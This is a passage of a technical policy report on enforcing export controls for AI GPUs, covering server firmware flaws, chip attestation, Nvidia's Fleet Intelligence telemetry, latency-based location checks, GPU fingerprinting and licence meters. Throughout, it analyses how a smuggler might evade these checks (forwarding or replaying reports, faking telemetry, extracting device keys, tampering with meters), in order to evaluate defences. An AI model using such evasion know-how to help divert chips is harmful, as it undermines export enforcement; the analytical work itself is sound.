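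## What a compromised server can fake: management controllers, microcode and host software

Even if every device key stays secret, a GPU's report has to pass through a server to reach a regulator, and several other components in that server can interfere with it. The host's operating system carries the report, and the CPU may run the protected virtual machine that collects and checks it. The baseboard management controller (BMC) can restart the server and replace its firmware. Network cards and the switches that connect GPUs to one another also run their own firmware.

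Nvidia designed the H100's confidential mode assuming that most of these parts might be under an attacker's control. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host's operating system and boot firmware, changes the GPU's settings through the BMC, and tries to load altered firmware onto the GPU. The mode is meant to stop this attacker from reading or altering a customer's data. It isn't meant to keep the machine working, because whoever runs a server can always switch it off, so it doesn't help a regulator deal with chips that stop responding.

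### Two kinds of flaw in management controllers

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware from a supplier. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in one of the most widely used packages, MegaRAC, from the American company AMI. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker skip the login if he could reach the BMC's management interface, either over the network or from the server's own operating system. He could then install malicious software, replace firmware, or damage it so badly that the server would no longer start. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on several models, including HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight H100s.

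AMI had already sent server makers a fix. Each maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner had to take servers out of service to install it. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not say who the attackers were or which servers they had attacked.

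Supermicro builds many of the servers that hold Nvidia's GPUs. Its BMCs are supposed to accept new firmware only if the company has signed it, but Nvidia's security researchers found a way past this check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September, the security company Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete (CVE-2025-7937) and that a similar flaw (CVE-2025-6198) could also defeat the BMC's root of trust. In both cases, the BMC took the list of parts to check from the uploaded file itself, so an altered file could pass.

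An attacker needed an administrator's login to the BMC to exploit the Supermicro flaws. They could then install their own BMC firmware, and reinstalling the operating system would not remove it. Supermicro released new firmware and said it knew of no attacks.

AMI's flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10, and Supermicro's received much lower ones, because most attackers don't have an administrator's login. An owner-adversary already has one, so AMI's flaw gives him almost nothing new, while Supermicro's flaws let him do something the server maker meant to prevent. He could make an altered BMC report any list of GPUs, temperatures or power use he liked to an inspector.

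AMI's flaw is more dangerous to honest owners, because an intruder could use it to take a law-abiding company's servers offline, and a regulator might mistake the outage for a sign of smuggling.

Neither company's flaws let anyone forge a GPU's signed report. A compromised BMC can deliver firmware to the GPU, but the GPU's secure boot still checks the signature. The attacker could load an older signed version, if rollback protection allows it, or switch off confidential computing. Either change would show up in the GPU's next signed report, which includes its firmware measurements and current security settings.

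### AMD's microcode check

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS tested H100s with Intel CPUs on Google's cloud. The GPU measures the firmware that the host's driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere with the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU, so the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. Intel also considers attesting both processors more secure than attesting the GPU alone.

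Intel's service for combining the two reports did not work on Google's platform at the time, so CENSUS joined them by hand:

1. The customer's computer sends the server a random number.
2. The server creates a certificate for itself and puts the random number and the certificate's fingerprint into the CPU's signed report.
3. The customer's computer checks the CPU's report and opens an encrypted connection using that certificate.
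4. Over this connection, the server returns the result of the GPU's attestation.

In step 4, the server generated the random number for the GPU's report. This is safe if the CPU's report proves that the server is running trusted code. But an attacker who has defeated the CPU's attestation could make the server reuse an old number and present an old GPU report as new.

A flaw in AMD's CPUs, CVE-2024-56161, undermined this kind of assurance. Google's security researchers reported it to AMD in September 2024, and the two companies disclosed it in February 2025. The CPUs were supposed to load only microcode that AMD had signed. But the fingerprint used in the signature check was secure only if one key stayed secret, and AMD had chosen an example key from a published standard. The researchers could therefore write their own microcode with the same fingerprint as a genuine update.

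As a demonstration, researchers changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. If a server used only that instruction to generate its challenges, it would issue the same challenge every time, and an old GPU report would pass.

The attacker needed administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. The owner has these rights from the start. AMD listed its first four generations of Zen processors as affected, including its EPYC server chips, and later added the fifth.

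The flaw undermined AMD's attestation because a report on a protected virtual machine is reliable only if the CPU keeps the host out of that machine's memory, which depends partly on microcode. The signed report includes the microcode's version number, but on an affected CPU that number no longer proved that AMD had written the microcode in use. An owner could therefore obtain a report with a genuine AMD signature for a virtual machine whose protection the owner had removed.

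AMD released new microcode that blocks the attack, along with firmware that lets a customer see in the attestation report whether the fix is in place. A verifier can therefore refuse reports from unpatched servers, so an owner who refuses the update keeps control of his CPU but can't pass the check. Requiring updates doesn't stop the TEE.fail attack, which also works on fully updated servers.

### Network cards and switches

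A compromised network card could drop, delay or copy a GPU's report, but could not change its signed contents. Some of these cards, such as Nvidia's BlueField-3, are themselves small computers. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes separate attestation for BlueField-3, three generations of ConnectX network cards and the NVLink 6 switch. Nvidia both vouches for these devices and supplies the reference measurements, as it does for its GPUs.

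Switches matter more if a government wants to limit how many GPUs can work together. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its attestation service can return, includes an optional field for the connections between a GPU and its NVLink switches. A regulator could use this field to notice that an owner had rearranged a cluster. But it doesn't cover ordinary network cables, and the few compromised devices that O'Gara and colleagues describe might use those to carry data between clusters.

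### One message from the chip to the regulator

Suppose Commerce uses an outside service to check one of the 2,400 GPUs in the Malaysian data centre. The service sends a random number to the GPU through a program and a driver on the owner's server. The GPU's signed report, which contains 64 measurement records, returns the same way, and the program may add readings of the GPU's temperature and power use.

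The table shows what an owner could do to this message without stealing a key or defeating the GPU's firmware.

| What the owner does | What the service sees | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a measurement in the signed report | An invalid signature | Nothing more is needed |
| Drops the report | No reply | A rule that treats long silence as a failed check |
| Delays the report | A valid but late reply | A deadline |
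| Sends an old report | The wrong random number | The service must choose the number, not the host |
| Forwards a report from a GPU elsewhere | A valid report from a genuine GPU | Sales records, and a search for identities that appear twice |
| Invents temperature or power readings | Plausible figures | Measurements from outside the server |

A rule for missing reports would follow common practice. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, suggests that a system that can't prove it is in a good state might lose access or be taken out of service. A company can do this to a machine on its own network, but a regulator can only act against the owner or, if the chip has a licence, stop renewing it.

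Delay is useful to an owner who runs unapproved firmware, such as an old signed version with a known flaw. When a challenge arrives, he could restart the GPU with approved firmware and then answer honestly. To prevent this, the service would need a deadline shorter than a restart, which would also catch some honest owners with slow networks. It would also have to send challenges at times the owner can't predict. If he runs the unapproved firmware for a share f of the time and the service sends k such challenges, the chance that he avoids detection is

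(1 − f)ᵏ

An owner who did this 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of escaping detection in 30 daily challenges, and one who did it 1% of the time would have about a 74% chance. An owner needs to defeat a licence check only while the chip is running unlicensed work, but running such work continuously would make him much easier to catch.

Forwarding is the hardest trick to detect from the message alone, because everything in a forwarded report is genuine, as in TEE.fail. The service would need to know which GPU should be in that server. Even then, an owner could keep the right GPU in another building or country and forward its replies.

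### What the chip signs in Fleet Intelligence

The agent for Fleet Intelligence, the tool Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to use, sends Nvidia signed evidence from the GPU and a much larger quantity of ordinary readings.

The ordinary readings stay under the owner's control until the agent sends them. Nvidia's *Architecture* traces them from the GPU through the driver and two layers of Nvidia's management software to the agent, all running on the owner's server. According to the agent's published description (Nvidia (2026)), they include power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory use, and data on the CPU, disks and network. An owner who wanted a busy GPU to look idle could alter these figures at any of those stages.

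He could also rewrite the agent, whose source code is public. Keeping the code secret would not make the agent much safer, since an owner with full control of a server could still feed it false readings. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent receives credentials for sending data to Nvidia when an owner enrols a server. These identify the customer's account but don't prove that the agent is unmodified.

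The signed part is more limited. Nvidia's service checks the GPU's evidence and returns the results in a token that the service signs. The table groups the main fields by who vouches for them.

| Field | Who stands behind it | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's identity and model | The chip | Forward a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere |
| Firmware measurements | The chip | Run other signed firmware between checks |
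| Random number | The chip | Fail to answer |
| Driver version | The chip, but only as a version number | Run a modified driver |
| Power, temperature, utilisation and memory use | The host | Report any plausible figures |
| Number of GPUs in a server | The host | Leave some out |
| Location label ("compute zone") | The owner, who types it in | Enter a false place |

The driver version is less reliable than it looks. Nvidia's service uses it to help find the right list of reference measurements, but CENSUS found that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads, not the driver running on the host.

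Nvidia's list of attestation results has no field for location, power or utilisation. Its dashboard shows compute zones "as passed from the agent", according to Nvidia's guide, so an owner could label a server in Shenzhen as Malaysian. A timing measurement might expose the false label.

Under the defaults in Nvidia's *Configuration*, the agent sends readings every minute, a list of hardware every hour and signed evidence every 24 hours, so Nvidia receives up to 1,440 sets of unsigned readings for each signed report. The server's administrator can shorten the interval between signed reports to five minutes, which would produce 288 a day, but can also leave out some of the readings or turn attestation off. These options are sensible in a monitoring product that customers choose to use. Nvidia could refuse to accept audits with gaps from the providers who now have to use the product, but it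 has not said whether it will.

The daily check is also predictable, because the agent runs it on a timer on the owner's machine. Nvidia says checks can run on demand too. If Nvidia's staff or a Commerce auditor could demand one without warning, the odds calculated above would apply to an owner who changed firmware between checks.

Replay of old evidence is probably not a serious weakness here. During enrolment, the agent stores the address of an Nvidia server that supplies random numbers, which suggests that Nvidia, not the owner, chooses the number that the evidence must contain. The company's evidence tool can accept a saved file in place of a live GPU, according to Nvidia's *Introduction*, but an old file would contain the wrong number. A regulator should avoid copying the GPU-only mode of Intel's attestation service, in which the software that collects the GPU's evidence also generates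 the number. That suits a customer checking a rented machine, but it would let a dishonest owner choose the number.

Fleet Intelligence also doesn't use the CPU's protected mode. According to a copy of Nvidia's installation instructions, its attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. The AMD microcode flaw and TEE.fail therefore don't weaken its signed evidence, which comes straight from the GPU. But nothing verifies the integrity of the agent or the driver. Nvidia could run the agent inside a protected virtual machine, which would make the readings harder to tamper with. Their reliability would then depend on the CPU maker's microcode and keys, and on the owner not reading the server's memory traffic with second-hand equipment.

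An auditor can check some of the unsigned readings against records that the owner doesn't keep. For example, 2,400 GPUs drawing 1,200 watts each would use about 2.9 megawatts, and the electricity company would have a record of it. If a smuggler had shipped the GPUs to China and invented busy readings for them, his electricity bill would be too small to match the readings. He could report the GPUs as idle instead, but an auditor would have good reason to visit a new company that had bought 2,400 expensive GPUs and left them idle for months.

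## What a location check proves when a key or firmware fails

An owner can type a false location into Fleet Intelligence, but no signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a message within a few milliseconds must be fairly close to the sender.

The regulator, the chip maker or a contractor runs landmark servers at known places. A check then goes as follows:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and records the time.
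2. The host passes the number to the chip.
3. The chip signs the number with its device key, or with an attestation key that the device key vouches for.
4. The host sends the signed reply back, and the landmark records when it arrives.
5. The landmark verifies the signature and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Both times come from the landmark's clock, so an owner gains nothing by changing his server's clock. In IAPS's outline of the method, each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay.

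### From a reply time to a distance

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time T, the chip is no farther away than

D = v × T/2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A one-millisecond round trip therefore means a one-way distance of at most about 100 km in fibre, or 150 km if the owner has a faster link, such as radio or lasers between satellites. The table shows the shortest possible reply times to a landmark in Singapore.

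| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

A chip in Shenzhen can't answer a location check in less than about 17 milliseconds, however much its owner spends on the connection. The regulator would set the limit at 13 milliseconds to rule out the whole Chinese mainland and Hainan. A chip that is really in Singapore could easily answer within that limit.

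The margin is much smaller when the landmark is far from the chip. In a worked example by IAPS, a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way. If the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be up to 1,400 km away, far enough to be in north-eastern China. IAPS found in rough experiments that the stricter vacuum assumption might fail honest chips more than half the time. More landmarks near the chips would reduce these failures.

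Signing takes time too, and the formula counts that time as distance. If a chip needs two milliseconds to sign, it can't prove that it is within 200 km even when it is next to the landmark. To meet CAIS Action Fund's radius of 50 miles, the round trip over fibre and the signing together could take no more than about 0.8 milliseconds. A regulator could subtract the expected signing time, but an owner who made his chip sign faster could keep it somewhat farther away than the check would show.

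### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't send it before the random number arrives, so a delay can only make the chip look farther away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from almost anywhere. IAPS notes that messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul.

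GPS lacks this property because it involves no question and answer. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite broadcasts, so anyone who transmits imitation broadcasts can choose those times and move the apparent position in any direction. IAPS cites one attack that cost about $200 and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Satellite signals also penetrate data centres poorly. Signals that carry proof of their origin would be harder to imitate, but an owner might still record them in one country and replay them in another.

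Timing offers protection only if the regulator uses the delay of each reply to set a maximum distance from the landmark. Many systems instead estimate a position by combining delays from several landmarks, and an owner can distort the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. Its later outline says that artificial delay "cannot defeat the verification system", which is true only if the regulator relies on strict maximum distances.

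It is unclear which kind of location check Nvidia uses, though it sounds more like an estimate. The Decoder reported that the company's software infers location from delays to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based methods.

A dishonest landmark can make a chip look closer by reporting a shorter time than it measured. In research that IAPS describes, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) combines signed measurements from many landmarks and is meant to work even if a large share of them are dishonest. A regulator who ran all the landmarks in secure buildings would need this protection less.

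A region lock would require chips to check their own location, but an owner with a private data centre can imitate the landmarks they rely on, as Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The chip would measure a short delay to a fake server in the next room. The landmarks therefore have to sign their messages as well.

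### What the owner gains from each failure

Suppose a smuggler has moved a GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen and wants it to pass a check by the Singapore landmark.

Someone who controls only the host can delay or drop replies, but neither helps him. He can't sign the random number without the chip, so the number has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

However, the landmark must time the signed reply itself. GPUs generally can't run the network protocol, so in IAPS's outline the CPU runs it and is allowed to relay only messages that the GPU has signed. If the landmark identified the GPU once and then timed ordinary pings, the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the pings and contact the GPU in Shenzhen only when it needed a signature. Thieves do something similar with wireless car keys, relaying the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside. Engineers have proposed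 timed exchanges as a defense against such relays since 1994, according to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026).

If the smuggler has compromised the GPU's firmware so that the chip signs whatever he gives it, its signed firmware measurements prove nothing, because he can have it sign false ones. But its replies still have to travel from Shenzhen, and he can't prepare them in advance unless he can predict the random numbers. A location check can therefore still work despite a firmware flaw that would defeat a licence check.

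There are two important exceptions. A firmware flaw might let the smuggler copy the signing key out of the chip, or he might use the device key to certify a new key that he has made himself and keeps on a computer in Singapore. The H100's device key certifies its attestation key in the same way, so a landmark that accepted any key with a valid certificate would accept his. Designers would have to keep the device key out of reach of the firmware that an owner is most likely to defeat. Rollback protection should stop him from reinstalling firmware that leaks keys, but Scher and Thiergart think the H100's current protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be necessary.

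An extracted device key breaks the check completely. The smuggler can copy the key to any computer in Singapore, and that computer will answer the landmark in a millisecond or two with a valid signature.

| What the smuggler has | What answers the landmark | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the host | The GPU in Shenzhen | 17 ms |
| Control of the firmware, with the keys still inside the chip | The GPU in Shenzhen | 17 ms |
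| A copy of the device key | Any computer in Singapore | Under 1 ms |

A valid reply to the location check within two milliseconds proves that something able to sign with the GPU's key is within 300 km of the landmark. It proves that the GPU itself is there only if nothing outside the GPU can sign with that key.

Nobody has publicly reported such an extraction. Unlike other key thieves, this smuggler wants to keep using the GPU in Shenzhen, so a method that destroys the chip while reading its key is useless to him. A software flaw that exposed the key would leave the chip intact.

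A smuggler with the key has no reason to let the real GPU contact a landmark, so only the copy in Singapore would appear, and the regulator would not see the same identity in two places.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Before a chip is sold, someone runs a test program on it many times, using random starting values called seeds, and records the results. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip an unused seed. The chip runs the program with that seed, and the server checks that the result matches the record and arrives on time.

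The program makes threads (small streams of work) across the GPU compete to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The seed determines which threads compete and how long each waits, so the owner can't reuse an old result for a new seed.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s. They ran it ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the GPU correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 100%" accuracy. The confidence interval for that result extends down to 98.5%, so the data can't rule out errors on 36 of 2,400 GPUs.

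The researchers acknowledge that larger fleets would probably need more recorded runs. They also haven't established whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. If it drifted, honest owners would fail the check. No one in the experiment tried to imitate a GPU. The check is secure only if no owner can simulate one chip's result on another machine quickly enough, and gaining confidence in that would probably take repeated attacks by skilled testers. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different test programs, so that an owner who had learned to imitate the known ones might still face a new one.

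The program's running time is a more immediate problem, because the landmark has to subtract it from the reply time before calculating the distance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds. That is more than the 26 milliseconds a round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore takes in fibre. The proof of concept is therefore much better at identifying a GPU than at locating one, and a usable version would need a far shorter program or an extremely predictable running time.

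Fingerprints also replace the secret in the chip with a secret list of seeds and results on the server. Anyone who stole the list could answer for every GPU on it from anywhere. Each seed is good for only one check, so daily checks for three years would use 1,095 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording them would take about seven hours per chip. Recording chips already sold would also require their owners' cooperation.

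### Certificates built from timing alone

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines a fingerprint of the GPU with measurements of network delay, for customers who rent GPUs and can't check the provider's claims. The method needs no key from Nvidia and no special access to the machine. A program measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The resulting map barely changed during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, a gaming card.

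The map also shows the type of GPU. An H200's computing units fall into two groups, each closer to one half of a cache, while a B200's are grouped by which of the package's two pieces of silicon they are on. A provider who billed for a B200 but supplied an older GPU would probably fail this test.

The evidence that the map identifies an individual GPU is weaker than Tee and Happel's. Alpay and Alpay distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these products have different numbers of computing units. An inspector facing 2,400 identical chips would need to tell apart GPUs of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay relied on earlier work.

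Their location results are more impressive. Using 169 measuring points around the world, they placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. The closest measuring point recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds. Another point recorded an impossibly short time, apparently because its own registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it. An earlier attempt, which timed messages sent from a rented machine in Sofia, did much worse and could not rule out Reykjavik.

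The measuring points timed replies from a network port on the server, but the fingerprint came from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint would expose a stand-in machine near the landmarks, but a dishonest provider might answer the network messages from the claimed site and forward the customer's program to a GPU in another country. The certificate would then combine genuine delays from one place with a genuine fingerprint from another. An owner might also replay a recorded fingerprint, because the fingerprint is stable. To prevent this, the GPU would have to compute a fresh fingerprint as part of the timed reply, which brings back the problem of the program's running time. Alpay and Alpay say that Nvidia's attestation is stronger where it is available, and that their certificate checks "cooperative hosts".

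### Chips that never answer

No timing method can locate a chip that is switched off or has no network connection. IAPS notes that chips can't respond to landmark servers during shipping and storage, so a location check gives no warning when someone diverts them on the way. The GPUs in the CNAS smuggling case spent time in a Malaysian data centre, but another smuggler could ship chips straight from the warehouse to China and claim that the data centre wasn't ready.

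Claims that chips are broken are easier to assess, at least when they cover many chips. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,400 GPUs would lose about 11 a year. Reporting 200 as broken would attract attention, but the owner could probably sell ten a year to China and report them as failures.

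Some data centres stay off the internet for security. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about a technique in which neighbouring machines regularly contact one another to check whether any are missing. It could work without an outside connection, but it shows only that the machines are together, so it would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole cluster.

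A regulator would need a registry of chips and their owners to notice a chip that had never contacted a landmark. With the registry, it could set a deadline for each chip's first reply, require owners to report resales and scrapped chips, and compare each reply with the chip's declared site. IAPS thinks a smuggler would then have to get chips registered near their true location, since shifting the apparent position by more than a few hundred kilometres would be hard to hide. But a smuggler with extracted keys could avoid this by putting the answering computers wherever the registry says the chips should be.

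Audits can cover chips that never connect. IAPS suggests that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and require owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Owners can send broken chips too, so they would have to keep the ones that fail. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with access to the chip might have time to bring it back. That would be hard to do repeatedly with chips he had already sold.

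On-site inspections need the chip's signature as much as remote checks do. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro had shipped servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. IAPS recommends testing whether the machines work, and suggests confirming a chip's serial number with a signed report from the powered-on chip. A replica with no working GPU would fail these checks unless the smuggler had extracted the keys from the real chips and hidden a small computer in the replica to sign the reports. The inspector could still detect the replica by giving it a large calculation that only a real GPU could finish in time.

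## Counting use and keeping time on a chip with no network

A smuggled chip that never answers a landmark server might still stop working if it needed a licence, because its allowance would run out wherever it was. But the chip would have to keep its own count of work done or time passed, and its owner would benefit if that count stopped, reset or went backwards.

A licence can cover a fixed amount of use, which the chip needs a counter to enforce, or end on a fixed date, which requires a clock that keeps running while the power is off. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a licence with both a signed budget and an expiry date, which the chip checks without network contact. The firmware licence that Petrie designed in 2024 has only a budget. This makes it easier to build on today's chips, but an owner can save up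 licences because they have no expiry date.

### Petrie's licence, from power-on to halt

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that the regulator signs. It contains three things: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the ID of the one chip it applies to, and a licence number that is higher than on any earlier licence for that chip. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The chip handles the file as follows:

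1. After secure boot, and again whenever its allowance runs out, the chip searches its storage for a usable licence. The chip ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than the highest it has used, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
2. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more licences and refuses to compute.
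3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used, in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Then it adds the allowance to its usage meter and starts work.
4. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The order within step 3 matters because the owner can cut the power at any moment. If the chip added the allowance before making the record, he could use some of it, cut the power, and present the same licence again. If it makes the record first, a power cut can waste a licence but can't let him use one twice.

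Petrie's sample licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 6.6 days on a GPU running at 1.755 billion cycles a second, roughly the top speed of an H100. A data centre with 2,400 such GPUs would need about 133,000 licences a year, so the owner and the regulator would have to automate most of the licensing work. The chip can store several licences in advance, so an honest owner does not have to face an interruption every week.

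Owners of chips with no internet connection could collect the chip IDs and send them to the regulator, even by email. Petrie suggests that the manufacturer's existing servers could distribute the signed licences. But Petrie argues that the manufacturer shouldn't decide who gets them, because it might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

### Ways round the meter

If an owner could change a chip's ID, one licence would work on thousands of chips. The ID therefore has to be as hard to alter as the record of used licences. A chip without a suitable ID could generate a random one and keep it in secure memory.

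An owner might also tamper with the wires that carry readings to the meter, which Petrie concedes is difficult to prevent in general. He proposes that the chip take several readings of the same activity and compare them. A mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as loss of the rest of the current licence, or the owner could keep tampering until an attempt went unnoticed. An honest owner with a faulty meter would lose at most 6.6 days of allowance under the sample licence, and the regulator could replace the lost allowance.

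The firmware must also compare the meter with the allowance frequently, and an owner may find a way to avoid this check. For example, if the chip checked its meter only when it started a new job, the owner could submit one job that ran for months. Petrie proposes tying the check to operations that the chip must perform often and the owner can't easily disable.

Petrie says least about the halt itself, noting only that its defences depend on how the manufacturer implements it. This gap is important because the signature, the licence number and the meter only determine when the chip should halt, so an owner who can disable the halt can ignore all of them.

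Designers also disagree about whether the chip should shut down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows either a shutdown or a severe slowdown. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which is about limiting AI models while they run, argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat calls for one and it would disrupt other work on the same system.

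A slowdown makes sense for expired licences too. An honest owner could still save his work and run diagnostics, while a smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. At $30,000 a chip, he would have paid $300 million for computing power worth $3 million.

Intel runs a commercial licensing scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they own. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an example of chip licensing already in use, and RAND noted its similarity to the 1% scheme. It shows that a chip maker can tie functions to a licence and sell the result to ordinary businesses. It is much weaker evidence that such a lock would hold against a hostile owner, because defeating Intel's lock would gain the owner only some extra functions on a working processor, whereas defeating an export licence would gain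 them the whole chip.

### What the chip should count

Petrie chose clock cycles because they roughly track the time a chip spends in use, which is a simple measure, and because every AI chip can count them. He aimed only to switch chips on or off, not to control what they do, so a regulator with other aims might prefer another unit. O'Gara and colleagues list several, though each leaves something out.

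| Unit | What it misses | How an owner might distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How hard the chip works; an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one | Slow or stop the clock |
| Clock cycles | How much the chip does in each cycle | Slow the computing cores during work that depends mainly on memory |
| Arithmetic operations | Work in circuits that the meter doesn't watch | Switch from floating-point to integer arithmetic if the meter counts only the former |
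| Data moved to and from memory | Calculations on data that stays within the processor | Compress data, or recalculate results instead of fetching them |
| Data moved between chips | Everything a chip does alone | Use training methods that exchange data less often |
| Energy | Differences in efficiency between chips and settings | Run the chip at a more efficient speed, or interfere with the power sensor |

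A count of clock cycles is harder to distort than a measurement of time. An owner who slows the clock that drives the computing cores slows both the meter and his work, so he gains only when the work is waiting for something else. Suppose a job is limited almost entirely by memory speed, and the owner lowers the cores' clock speed by a third. The job might take hardly any longer but would use a third fewer cycles, so a 6.6-day licence would last nearly ten days. That is a modest gain for a smuggler, and driving the meter from a different clock on the chip could remove it. Petrie expects AI chips to have several clocks, which the firmware could also compare to detect tampering.

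A licence for cycles does limit how much arithmetic a chip can do. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so the sample licence covers no more than about 5.7 × 10²⁰. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run of that size would use about 17,500 licences if the chips ran at full speed, or about 44,000 if they averaged 40% of it. On 10,000 chips, even the larger number is fewer than five licences per chip, or about a month's normal supply. A regulator who issued enough licences for ordinary business would therefore also allow the training of a very large model. Counting cycles can keep chips from smugglers, but it can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work on a licensed chip.

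Counting operations directly would show more. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic on its links to other GPUs and to the host. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the least secure against a hostile owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset such counters. A licensing meter would have to block resets except when permitted, such as when the owner installs a new licence.

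Several meters would be harder to fool than one. A chip that reported little arithmetic but heavy memory traffic and high power use would look suspicious. But the thresholds for suspicion would have to be loose, because legitimate workloads differ greatly in how much arithmetic they do per second.

*Resourced Authority* also lists tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, as a possible unit. Tokens would be convenient for limiting a chatbot, but a GPU's circuits don't distinguish them from other data. The software that runs the model would probably have to count them, and the owner controls that software.

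### Where the chip keeps its record

Under Petrie's design, the chip has to remember the highest licence number it has used, even when the power is off. Ordinary flash memory keeps data without power, but an owner can copy its contents before using a licence and write the copy back afterwards. The chip would then find no record of the licence and accept it again. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old record would also have a valid signature.

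Fuses solve this problem because nobody can restore them to an earlier state. The chip can count licences by writing one fuse for each. O'Gara and colleagues think this is practical only for rare events, such as licence activations. Petrie guessed that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. The table shows how long each licence would have to last for the fuses to cover five years of continuous use.

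| Spare fuses | Time each licence must last |
|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 300 | 6 days |
| 2,000 | Just under a day |

Petrie's later design, with thousands of locks on each chip, could include the 2,000 fuses needed for daily licences. A firmware update can't add fuses to chips already sold, so a regulator might have to issue 18-day licences for those chips.

Restarts use up fuses too. As with Petrie's locks, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so it has to start another licence. Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and 18-day licences, and its owner restarts it every 30 days. It would use one licence in full and lose the last six days of another, so it would write two fuses a month and run out after a little over four years. The designer would have to choose whether the chip then refuses all new licences or stops checking for reused ones.

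The chip could avoid these losses by saving its remaining allowance whenever it changes, but flash memory is slow to write and wears out. A common rating is 100,000 rewrites, which a chip saving its allowance every second would reach in little more than a day. Saving every hour for five years would take only about 44,000 rewrites, but an owner could then cut the power just before each save and do most of an hour's work without it being counted.

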